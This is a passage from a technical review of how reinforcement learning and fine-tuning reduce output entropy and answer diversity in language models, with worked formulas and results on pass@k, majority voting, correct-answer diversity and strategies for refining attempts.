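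The curve also accurately predicted results later in training, which matters because a good fit between two steadily changing quantities proves little by itself. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms also gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

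The mechanism behind the fall depends on which answers earn rewards. To a first approximation, when training changes each token's score by Δz,

change in H ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance runs over the tokens that could come next and p is each token's current probability. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, giving an entropy of 0.33. If training rewards the common token and raises it to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If training rewards the rare token and raises it to 0.2, entropy increases to 0.50. Entropy falls in practice because the tokens that lead to right answers are mostly those that the model already favours. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

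There is also a limit that no algorithm can avoid. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the highest possible entropy falls as expected reward rises, once the model does better than random choice. If a problem has N possible answers, K of them right, and the model is right with probability C, entropy is highest when all right answers are equally likely and all wrong ones are too:

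maximum H = −C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C) + C log K + (1 − C) log(N − K)

Here H is the entropy over complete answers. If 10 of 1,000 possible answers are right, the maximum H is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 865 answers at 10% accuracy, 199 at 50% and 22 at 90%. At 100% accuracy it is equivalent to 10, because the model can still spread its choices evenly over the right answers. Some loss of entropy is therefore unavoidable as accuracy rises, but entropy need not reach zero at 100% accuracy if there is more than one right answer.

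### Challenges to the fitted curve

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with training data that the current model had not generated. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy. How entropy changed depended on the model, the variety of the training data and technical settings.

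One such setting is clipping, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to stop pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that limiting decreases raises entropy, while limiting increases lowers it. This happened even when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received random rewards, which carry no information about right answers, so entropy can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

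In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six reinforcement learning methods. The methods that kept more entropy were not consistently more or less accurate than the others. GTPO, a method designed to control entropy, drove it close to zero early in training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, compared with 71.8% for GRPO, a standard method that rewards answers scoring above their group's average.

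This contradicts the fitted curve less than it may seem to. Cui and colleagues describe how accuracy and entropy change within a run that does not specially control entropy, whereas Yu and colleagues compare the ends of runs that control it in different ways. The curve also predicts good accuracy at nearly zero entropy. The comparison does show that final entropy is a poor guide to which method works best. The detailed rankings are less reliable, because each method had only one training run per size and several of the tests were small.

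GTPO's low entropy hurt its results when the model could make many attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the smaller GTPO model solved 85.6% of MATH500 at least once, while the GRPO model solved 93.0%. Their single-answer accuracies were much closer, at 61.0% and 63.8%.

Yu and colleagues also found that failed solutions usually have higher entropy per token than successful ones, even on the same questions. Average entropy can therefore fall because more solutions succeed. For example, if successful solutions have an entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.4, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind has become more predictable.

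### What happens when researchers intervene

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the conflicting findings and asks whether entropy directly affects performance. This cannot be determined from trends over training, because the same updates change both entropy and performance. Experiments that raise or lower entropy are more informative, though most also change other aspects of training.

The simplest intervention adds an entropy bonus to the reward. According to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studies training on very few examples, this often raises entropy so much that the model writes incoherent text and does badly on many tasks. Other methods it compared kept entropy moderate but still performed much worse than the paper's own method.

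Changing the clipping limits gives finer control over entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), accuracy in mathematics was lower when entropy collapsed or exploded than when it stayed in a stable range. This is evidence that a middle level of entropy is useful. However, *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that loosening the upper limit stopped entropy from collapsing in Qwen3-8B but accuracy still stalled later, so the collapse was not the only obstacle.

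Cui and colleagues designed two methods that act only on the tokens with high covariance, which account for most of the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a small random share of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to those with the highest covariance. nano-verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for training software, gives their results on several mathematics tests. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average score was 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with a looser upper clipping limit, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 2 points.

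These results best support the view that preserving entropy improves accuracy, but they held up only partly when Yu and colleagues used the same methods on smaller models. The figures are percentages of MATH500 problems solved with one answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 72.8 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 68.6 |

KL-Cov did worse than GRPO at both sizes, although it had the best average over five tests at the larger size. Clip-Cov did slightly better than GRPO, but its 7-billion-parameter run later broke down. Over 400 steps, its accuracy in checks during training fell from 60.8% to 0.2% as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. The table uses the version from before the breakdown. Cui and colleagues saw much larger gains at 32 billion parameters, a size that Yu and colleagues did not test, so the benefit may depend on scale.

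Lowering entropy can also improve accuracy, at least when accuracy is measured on a single answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that uses no right answers and rewards a model only for having low entropy. As the title indicates, reasoning improved. This makes sense if the answers a model favours are usually right, because making them more likely then raises accuracy.

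All these methods control how random the model's choices are, without distinguishing variety in content from variety in wording. Springer and colleagues tried to preserve only variety in content. Their method treats an answer y to a prompt x as the result of two choices, first what to write about (z) and then how to write it:

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z), where the sum runs over possible contents z

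Ordinary fine-tuning changes both R and Q. If the examples cover a narrow range of content, R narrows too. To keep R as it was, Springer and colleagues put a short description of the content, such as its topic and the people in it, before each document during pretraining. In fine-tuning, they put similar descriptions before the answers but did not train the model to predict them. When the model answers a new prompt, it first writes a description and then an answer that matches it.

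In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model on story prompts. At similar quality, it lost as little as one-sixth as much diversity as ordinary fine-tuning. The descriptions overlap with the labels that Springer and colleagues used to score the stories, which may favour the method on that test. But diversity was also higher on three other sets of open-ended prompts. These prompts have no single right answer, so the gains do not show that the method would help in mathematics. Developers also cannot simply apply it to an existing assistant, because the model has to learn the descriptions during pretraining.

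## Lost errors, lost methods and the value of variety

A model's answers can become more alike because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it uses fewer of the methods that lead to a right answer. Embedding dissimilarity over all answers falls in both cases.

### When only the mistakes disappear

Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem, two right and two wrong. The two right answers have a dissimilarity of 0.1, and every other pair has a dissimilarity of 0.6. The average over the six pairs is (0.1 + 5 × 0.6)/6, or about 0.52. After training, all four answers are right and every pair has a dissimilarity of 0.1, so the average is 0.10. The average has fallen by about four fifths, even though the right answers differ as much as before.

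The same thing happens gradually as accuracy rises. If a model is right with probability p on each independent attempt, the expected dissimilarity is

D = p² × D(right, right) + 2p(1 − p) × D(right, wrong) + (1 − p)² × D(wrong, wrong)

where each D on the right-hand side is the average for that kind of pair. With values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, raising p from 50% to 90% lowers the total from 0.475 to 0.195, although none of the three averages has changed.

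Correct-answer diversity removes this effect by using only the correct responses. In the four-response example, it is 0.1 both before and after training.

### How much of the loss remains among right answers

Karouzos and colleagues computed both versions for the Olmo 3 models, which lost most of their embedding dissimilarity between the base model and the finished assistants. They then asked how much of the fall persists when only right answers count:

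persisting share = fall in correct-answer diversity / fall in diversity over all answers

| Task | What counts as right | Persisting share |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with format rules) | the response obeys the rules | 83% |
| GSM8K and two parts of MATH | the final answer matches | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | the program passes its tests | 38% |
| HumanEval | the program passes its tests | under 10% |

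Nearly all the diversity lost on HumanEval therefore came from failed programs, but mistakes explain little of the loss on IFEval. The base model's correct answers on IFEval were nearly as varied as its answers overall (0.333 against 0.349), because a response can obey a format rule while discussing almost anything. The finished Instruct model scored about 0.155 both for correct answers and for all answers.

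The persisting share calculated from those IFEval averages is 91%, not 83%. The published averages for Instruct also give shares of 60% to 70% in mathematics and 62% on MBPP, which would put MBPP level with mathematics. The HumanEval share stays at about 10%. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the large difference between HumanEval and IFEval holds either way.

Measures designed for code also suggest a real narrowing on MBPP. One compares the syntax trees of correct programs and is higher when their structures differ more. It fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering. The fall was smaller on HumanEval, from 0.59 to 0.53.

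The decomposition requires answers that a program can check, so it covers six of the 15 tasks and leaves out stories and conversations about values, where the total loss was among the largest. It also requires at least two right responses to a problem, so the averages for a weak model and a strong one may cover different problems. Averaging only over problems that both models answered correctly at least twice would make the comparison fairer.

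Even a fair comparison would not measure how many methods the model uses. Correct-answer diversity uses the same encoder as total diversity, and it may fall because the model has lost a method or because it has settled on one style of explanation.

### Counting usable answers

Correct-answer diversity ignores how many right answers a model produces. Someone who draws 32 answers and throws away the bad ones also cares about the number that remain. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine the two in one score:

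effective semantic diversity = number of different valid answers / number of answers sampled

They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe an input but let the model decide what to compute from it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a value. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same output for every test input, so the score can be computed without an encoder or a judge.

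Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which four are valid, and all four are distinct. An assistant also writes 32 programs, of which 30 are valid, but only ten of those are distinct. If the score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number written, the base model scores 4/32, or 0.13, and the assistant scores 10/32, or 0.31. The assistant provides more usable variety even though two thirds of its valid programs are repeats.

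Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Positive values favour reinforcement learning.

| Measure on programs | Difference |
|---|---|
| Embedding measure, all programs | −2.29 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 |
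| Semantic diversity, valid programs only | −3.12 |

Reinforcement learning made valid programs more repetitive but produced so many more of them that the combined score rose. All three results are compatible because they describe different properties of the same programs.

To compare sets of different sizes, Shypula and colleagues also define a version of the combined score that averages over pairs. It scores a pair 0 if both programs are broken or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise. Its weakness is that it counts a valid program paired with a broken one as a difference. If 16 of 32 programs are broken and the other 16 are identical, the score is 256/496, or 0.52, although the set contains only one distinct valid program. The comparison among valid programs avoids this problem because it has no mixed pairs.

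For 100 creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of the stories and their similarity, and each pair's score was quality × quality × (1 − similarity). Preference-tuned models again scored higher than models with only supervised fine-tuning. But the formula multiplies two quality ratings, so if both rise from 0.5 to 0.9, their product more than triples, and the stories could lose two thirds of their dissimilarity and still score higher. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting diversity and quality separately, using the number of groups of equivalent answers for diversity and the average score from a second model for quality. Base models' answers were more varied than aligned models' but scored lower on quality.

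Some training methods reward both diversity and quality. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) adds a diversity term based on the determinant of the responses' similarity matrix. For two responses with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is zero for identical responses and one for unrelated ones. The paper reports more semantic diversity on stories, summaries and reasoning tasks with little loss of quality. *Diverse Preference Optimization* sets a quality threshold and trains the model to prefer the most unusual response above it. Its best version used 35% more distinct words than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a reward model rated its responses higher. Training can therefore change the trade-off between diversity and quality, though a higher count of distinct words is weak evidence that the ideas differ.

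### How a vote turns variety into accuracy

Variety among answers can also help a system find one right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three voters are each right with probability p. If they are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent voters are each right with probability p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Three voters who always agree stay at 60%, because the extra votes add no information. Independence helps only if the voters are right more often than not. At p = 0.4, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

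Pass@k needs only one success, so independent attempts always help.

| Three voters | Majority right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Identical, right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| Identical, right 40% of the time | 40% | 40% |

Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, which helps the vote by making any one of them less likely to win. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time and the system breaks ties at random, the vote is right 49.6% of the time when their errors never coincide, compared with 35.2% when wrong voters always give the same answer. Correct-answer diversity does not measure this variety among wrong answers.

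A single model's samples are independent draws on any given question, so the sense in which they can be "identical voters" needs explaining. Suppose two models are both 60% accurate on questions with two possible answers. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, while the second is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A majority vote over 15 samples per question raises the first model's accuracy to about 79% and leaves the second's at 60%. The second model's samples behave like identical voters because they all give the same final answer to a given question.

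A vote therefore depends on how final answers vary within each question. Different methods matter only through their effect on those answers.

### Gains from voting in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared a single answer with a majority vote over 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. They attribute the difference to Think's correct answers, which are nearly identical and so provide no independent signal.

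Think also had far less to gain from voting. A vote can only choose an answer that appears among the samples, and every model's samples included a right answer for 94% to 97% of the GSM8K problems. Voting could therefore raise Think's accuracy by at most about 4 points, compared with almost 39 for the base model.

Comparing models at equal accuracy removes most of this difference. On MATH-Algebra, Think with its written reasoning switched off solved about as many problems as RL-Zero-Math, the base model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The published figures also allow a comparison with the base model.

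| Model, MATH-Algebra | One answer | Correct-answer diversity | Gain from voting | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, reasoning off | 48.6% | 0.055 | 7 points | 68.2% |
| RL-Zero-Math | about 49% | 0.119 | 15 points | 79.2% |
| Base | 50.0% | 0.119 | 9 points | 75.6% |

RL-Zero-Math had twice the correct-answer diversity of Think and gained twice as much from repeated sampling, which Karouzos and colleagues take as evidence that this diversity determines the gain. But the base model had the same correct-answer diversity as RL-Zero-Math and gained only 2 points more than Think, which weakens that claim. With 500 problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance, which might explain the base model's result but also part of RL-Zero-Math's advantage over Think.

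CRUXEval, in which a model predicts the output of a program, is a better test of whether low accuracy alone leads to large gains.

| Model, CRUXEval | One answer | Majority of 16 | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.4% | 36.0% | 61.0% |
| Think | 15.8% | 29.4% | 65.5% |
| Instruct | 18.0% | 21.0% | 76.2% |

All three models had low enough accuracy to gain a lot from voting, but low accuracy did not guarantee a large gain. Instruct had a right answer among its samples most often, yet gained the least. Correct-answer diversity does not explain the order of the gains either, since Instruct scored 0.139 and Think 0.074. More likely, a repeated wrong answer often outnumbered Instruct's right ones. Counting how often each final answer appeared would test this.

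On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every version tested. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, Think from 8.6% to 6.9% and Instruct from 8.1% to 8.0%. These drops are about the size of one standard error, but all 16 comparisons show a drop. The result resembles the case of voters who are right 40% of the time, because the misconception is the most common answer and wins the vote. The base model's pass@k was much higher, with at least one right answer to 28.5% of the same questions.

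Karouzos and colleagues conclude that losing diversity amplifies errors of this kind. But the base model lost more from voting than Instruct did, even though its answers were far more varied, so variety does not protect a vote when the most likely answer is wrong.

### Sampling more or refining a few attempts

A system with a fixed budget can start fewer solutions and use the rest of the budget to work further on the promising ones. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues) derives when this should help and tests the prediction on eight models.

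The derivation groups solutions into approaches, such as induction or a direct calculation. The model picks approach i with probability πᵢ and then succeeds with probability θᵢ, so a random attempt succeeds with probability θ̄ = Σ πᵢθᵢ. A system spends a share α of its N attempts on exploring, and the rest on the best approach it has found, which succeeds with probability θ*. Refining does at least as well as random sampling if

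(1 − α) × log[1/(1 − θ*)] ≥ log[1/(1 − θ̄)]

Suppose there are 16 attempts, a random one succeeds 20% of the time and the best approach succeeds 50% of the time. The formula then allows up to 10 attempts for exploring. If the model picks the best approach 30% of the time, seven attempts are enough to find it with a probability above 90%, so refining can be the better strategy. If the model picks it 10% of the time, reaching that probability takes 22 attempts, more than the 16 available.

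The condition favours refining by assuming that the system can recognise the best approach, but it also counts against refining because it gives exploratory attempts no credit for right answers. If every exploratory attempt were a complete solution and earned credit when right, switching to the best approach could never do worse than sampling at random. The formula therefore suits systems that explore with unfinished solutions.

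The experiments used 1,024 of the roughly 1,400 problems at the hardest level of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. Each system generated up to 32 openings of fewer than 256 tokens, kept the six that seemed most promising and distinct, and spent the remaining budget refining them. One version restarted failed solutions from points where the model had been uncertain, while in the other the model criticised its failed solution and tried again. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one right answer within a budget of 16.

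| Model | Separate samples | Restart at uncertain points | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruct | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B, reinforcement learning | 68.9 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruct | 68.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
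| Nemotron-3 30B, post-trained | 49.9 | 64.4 | 69.4 |

Refining helped every post-trained model, though barely for Qwen instruct, and badly hurt two of the three base models. The paper attributes this difference to diversity. Base models give varied answers and still have many approaches to discover, so concentrating on six openings leaves many of those approaches unexplored. Post-trained models repeat a few approaches anyway, so they gain more from carrying them out better.

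To check that the models differed as expected, the study measured up to 32 responses per problem with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct responses. Base models scored higher than instruct models in all three families. Splitting the responses by correctness showed that much of the base models' variety came from wrong answers. A related measure, the typical distance of a response's embedding from the centre of its set, gives the size of the difference:

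| Base model | Right responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 0.41 | 0.57 |

For the instruct models, right and wrong responses were about equally spread out.

Diversity does not account for all the results. OLMo's base model was more varied than Qwen's by this measure, with an overall distance of 0.40 against 0.35, yet refining improved OLMo's results and lowered Qwen's by about 26 points. The largest gains also went to the models with the lowest starting scores. Nemotron's post-trained version often ran out of tokens before answering, which the paper gives as the reason for both its low baseline and its large improvement. Both refining methods also act only on failed solutions, so they need a way to identify failures.

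A small training experiment gave a similar result. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model reached a best accuracy of 16% when its training solutions were collected by restarting at uncertain points, compared with 27% with ordinary sampling. The post-trained version reached 59% and 61%, respectively.

Variety can also help within a single answer, when a model abandons one approach and tries another. Suppose a model starts with a weak approach 80% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time, and each attempt succeeds 20% of the time with the weak approach and 60% with the strong one. Repeating the same approach after a failure solves the problem within two attempts 45.6% of the time. Switching after a failure solves it 68% of the time, because a failure is evidence that the model chose the weak approach. *Know Thy Reasoner* derives the general condition under which switching is better but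 does not test it, because a model that writes "Wait" may or may not be changing its approach.

### Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually raises a model's accuracy when it gives one answer per problem. Researchers disagree about whether it also enlarges the set of problems the model can solve at all. The usual test is pass@k with a large k, which shows how many problems the model solves at least occasionally.

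The two scores can rank two models differently. Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 0.1, and a trained version solves half of them with probability 0.8 and never solves the others.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt and far worse with 16.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such a crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training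 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. They conclude that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but causes it to lose some others.

A base model might instead catch up through lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Programs that must pass a set of tests are even harder to guess, and the curves crossed on programming problems too.

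They also used the base model to score solutions by negative log-likelihood. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they resembled answers the base model readily produces. This evidence is thin because it comes from 16 solutions to each of two competition problems.

The loss of entropy explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling more randomly apparently did not restore the lost solutions. By contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger model raised its whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

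*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, by Dang, Baek and colleagues, had reported a decline in pass@k earlier in 2025. Yue and colleagues cite it as evidence of a decline after reinforcement learning, while Karouzos and colleagues cite it for one after supervised fine-tuning.

### Replies to the claim

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts the decline but disputes its meaning. It starts from the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The slope, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, is the gain in pass@k per unit of improvement in p. For 256 attempts, the slope is about 198 at p = 0.001 but almost zero at p = 1/8. Training commonly samples eight solutions per problem, so a problem with even one success has an estimated p of at least 1/8 and a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely improve the score, but it still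 concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. On two harder sets of problems, single-answer accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Much of the variety was therefore lost for almost no gain in accuracy, and stopping earlier would have avoided that loss.

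Chen, Zheng and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, which is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning need not reduce coverage. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts also became solvable, though more went from solved to unsolved. These newly solved problems are weaker evidence, because the unchanged base model would also solve some of them in a second set of attempts. A model with a 0.001 probability of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

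*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the loss occurs on boundary problems, which the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is an 85% chance that eight samples contain no correct answer. Training can then settle on a wrong approach before it rewards the right one. The paper's remedy protects rare solutions that the base model already has, and the paper does not claim that it finds new ones.

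Others argue in reply that making a model more reliable can let it solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of success at each step. With 50 steps and a success rate of 80% per step, a model completes about one solution in 70,000, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If the success rate on those same steps rises to 95%, the model completes about 8% of solutions, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

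*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on the model's internal features. It identifies 13 that had no measurable role in reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as newly built reasoning behaviour. They could also be a more reliable way of producing solutions that the base model found occasionally, so they do not settle whether training expanded the set of problems the model can solve.

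Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. If a solution counts as new only when the base model could never produce it, almost nothing qualifies, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability. If it counts as new when the base model fails to produce it within a practical limit, such as 256 attempts, then whether training produces new solutions depends on the problems and the training method. Yue and colleagues found that standard training can lose rare right answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found the same, but also found that choosing different training problems can avoid a net loss.
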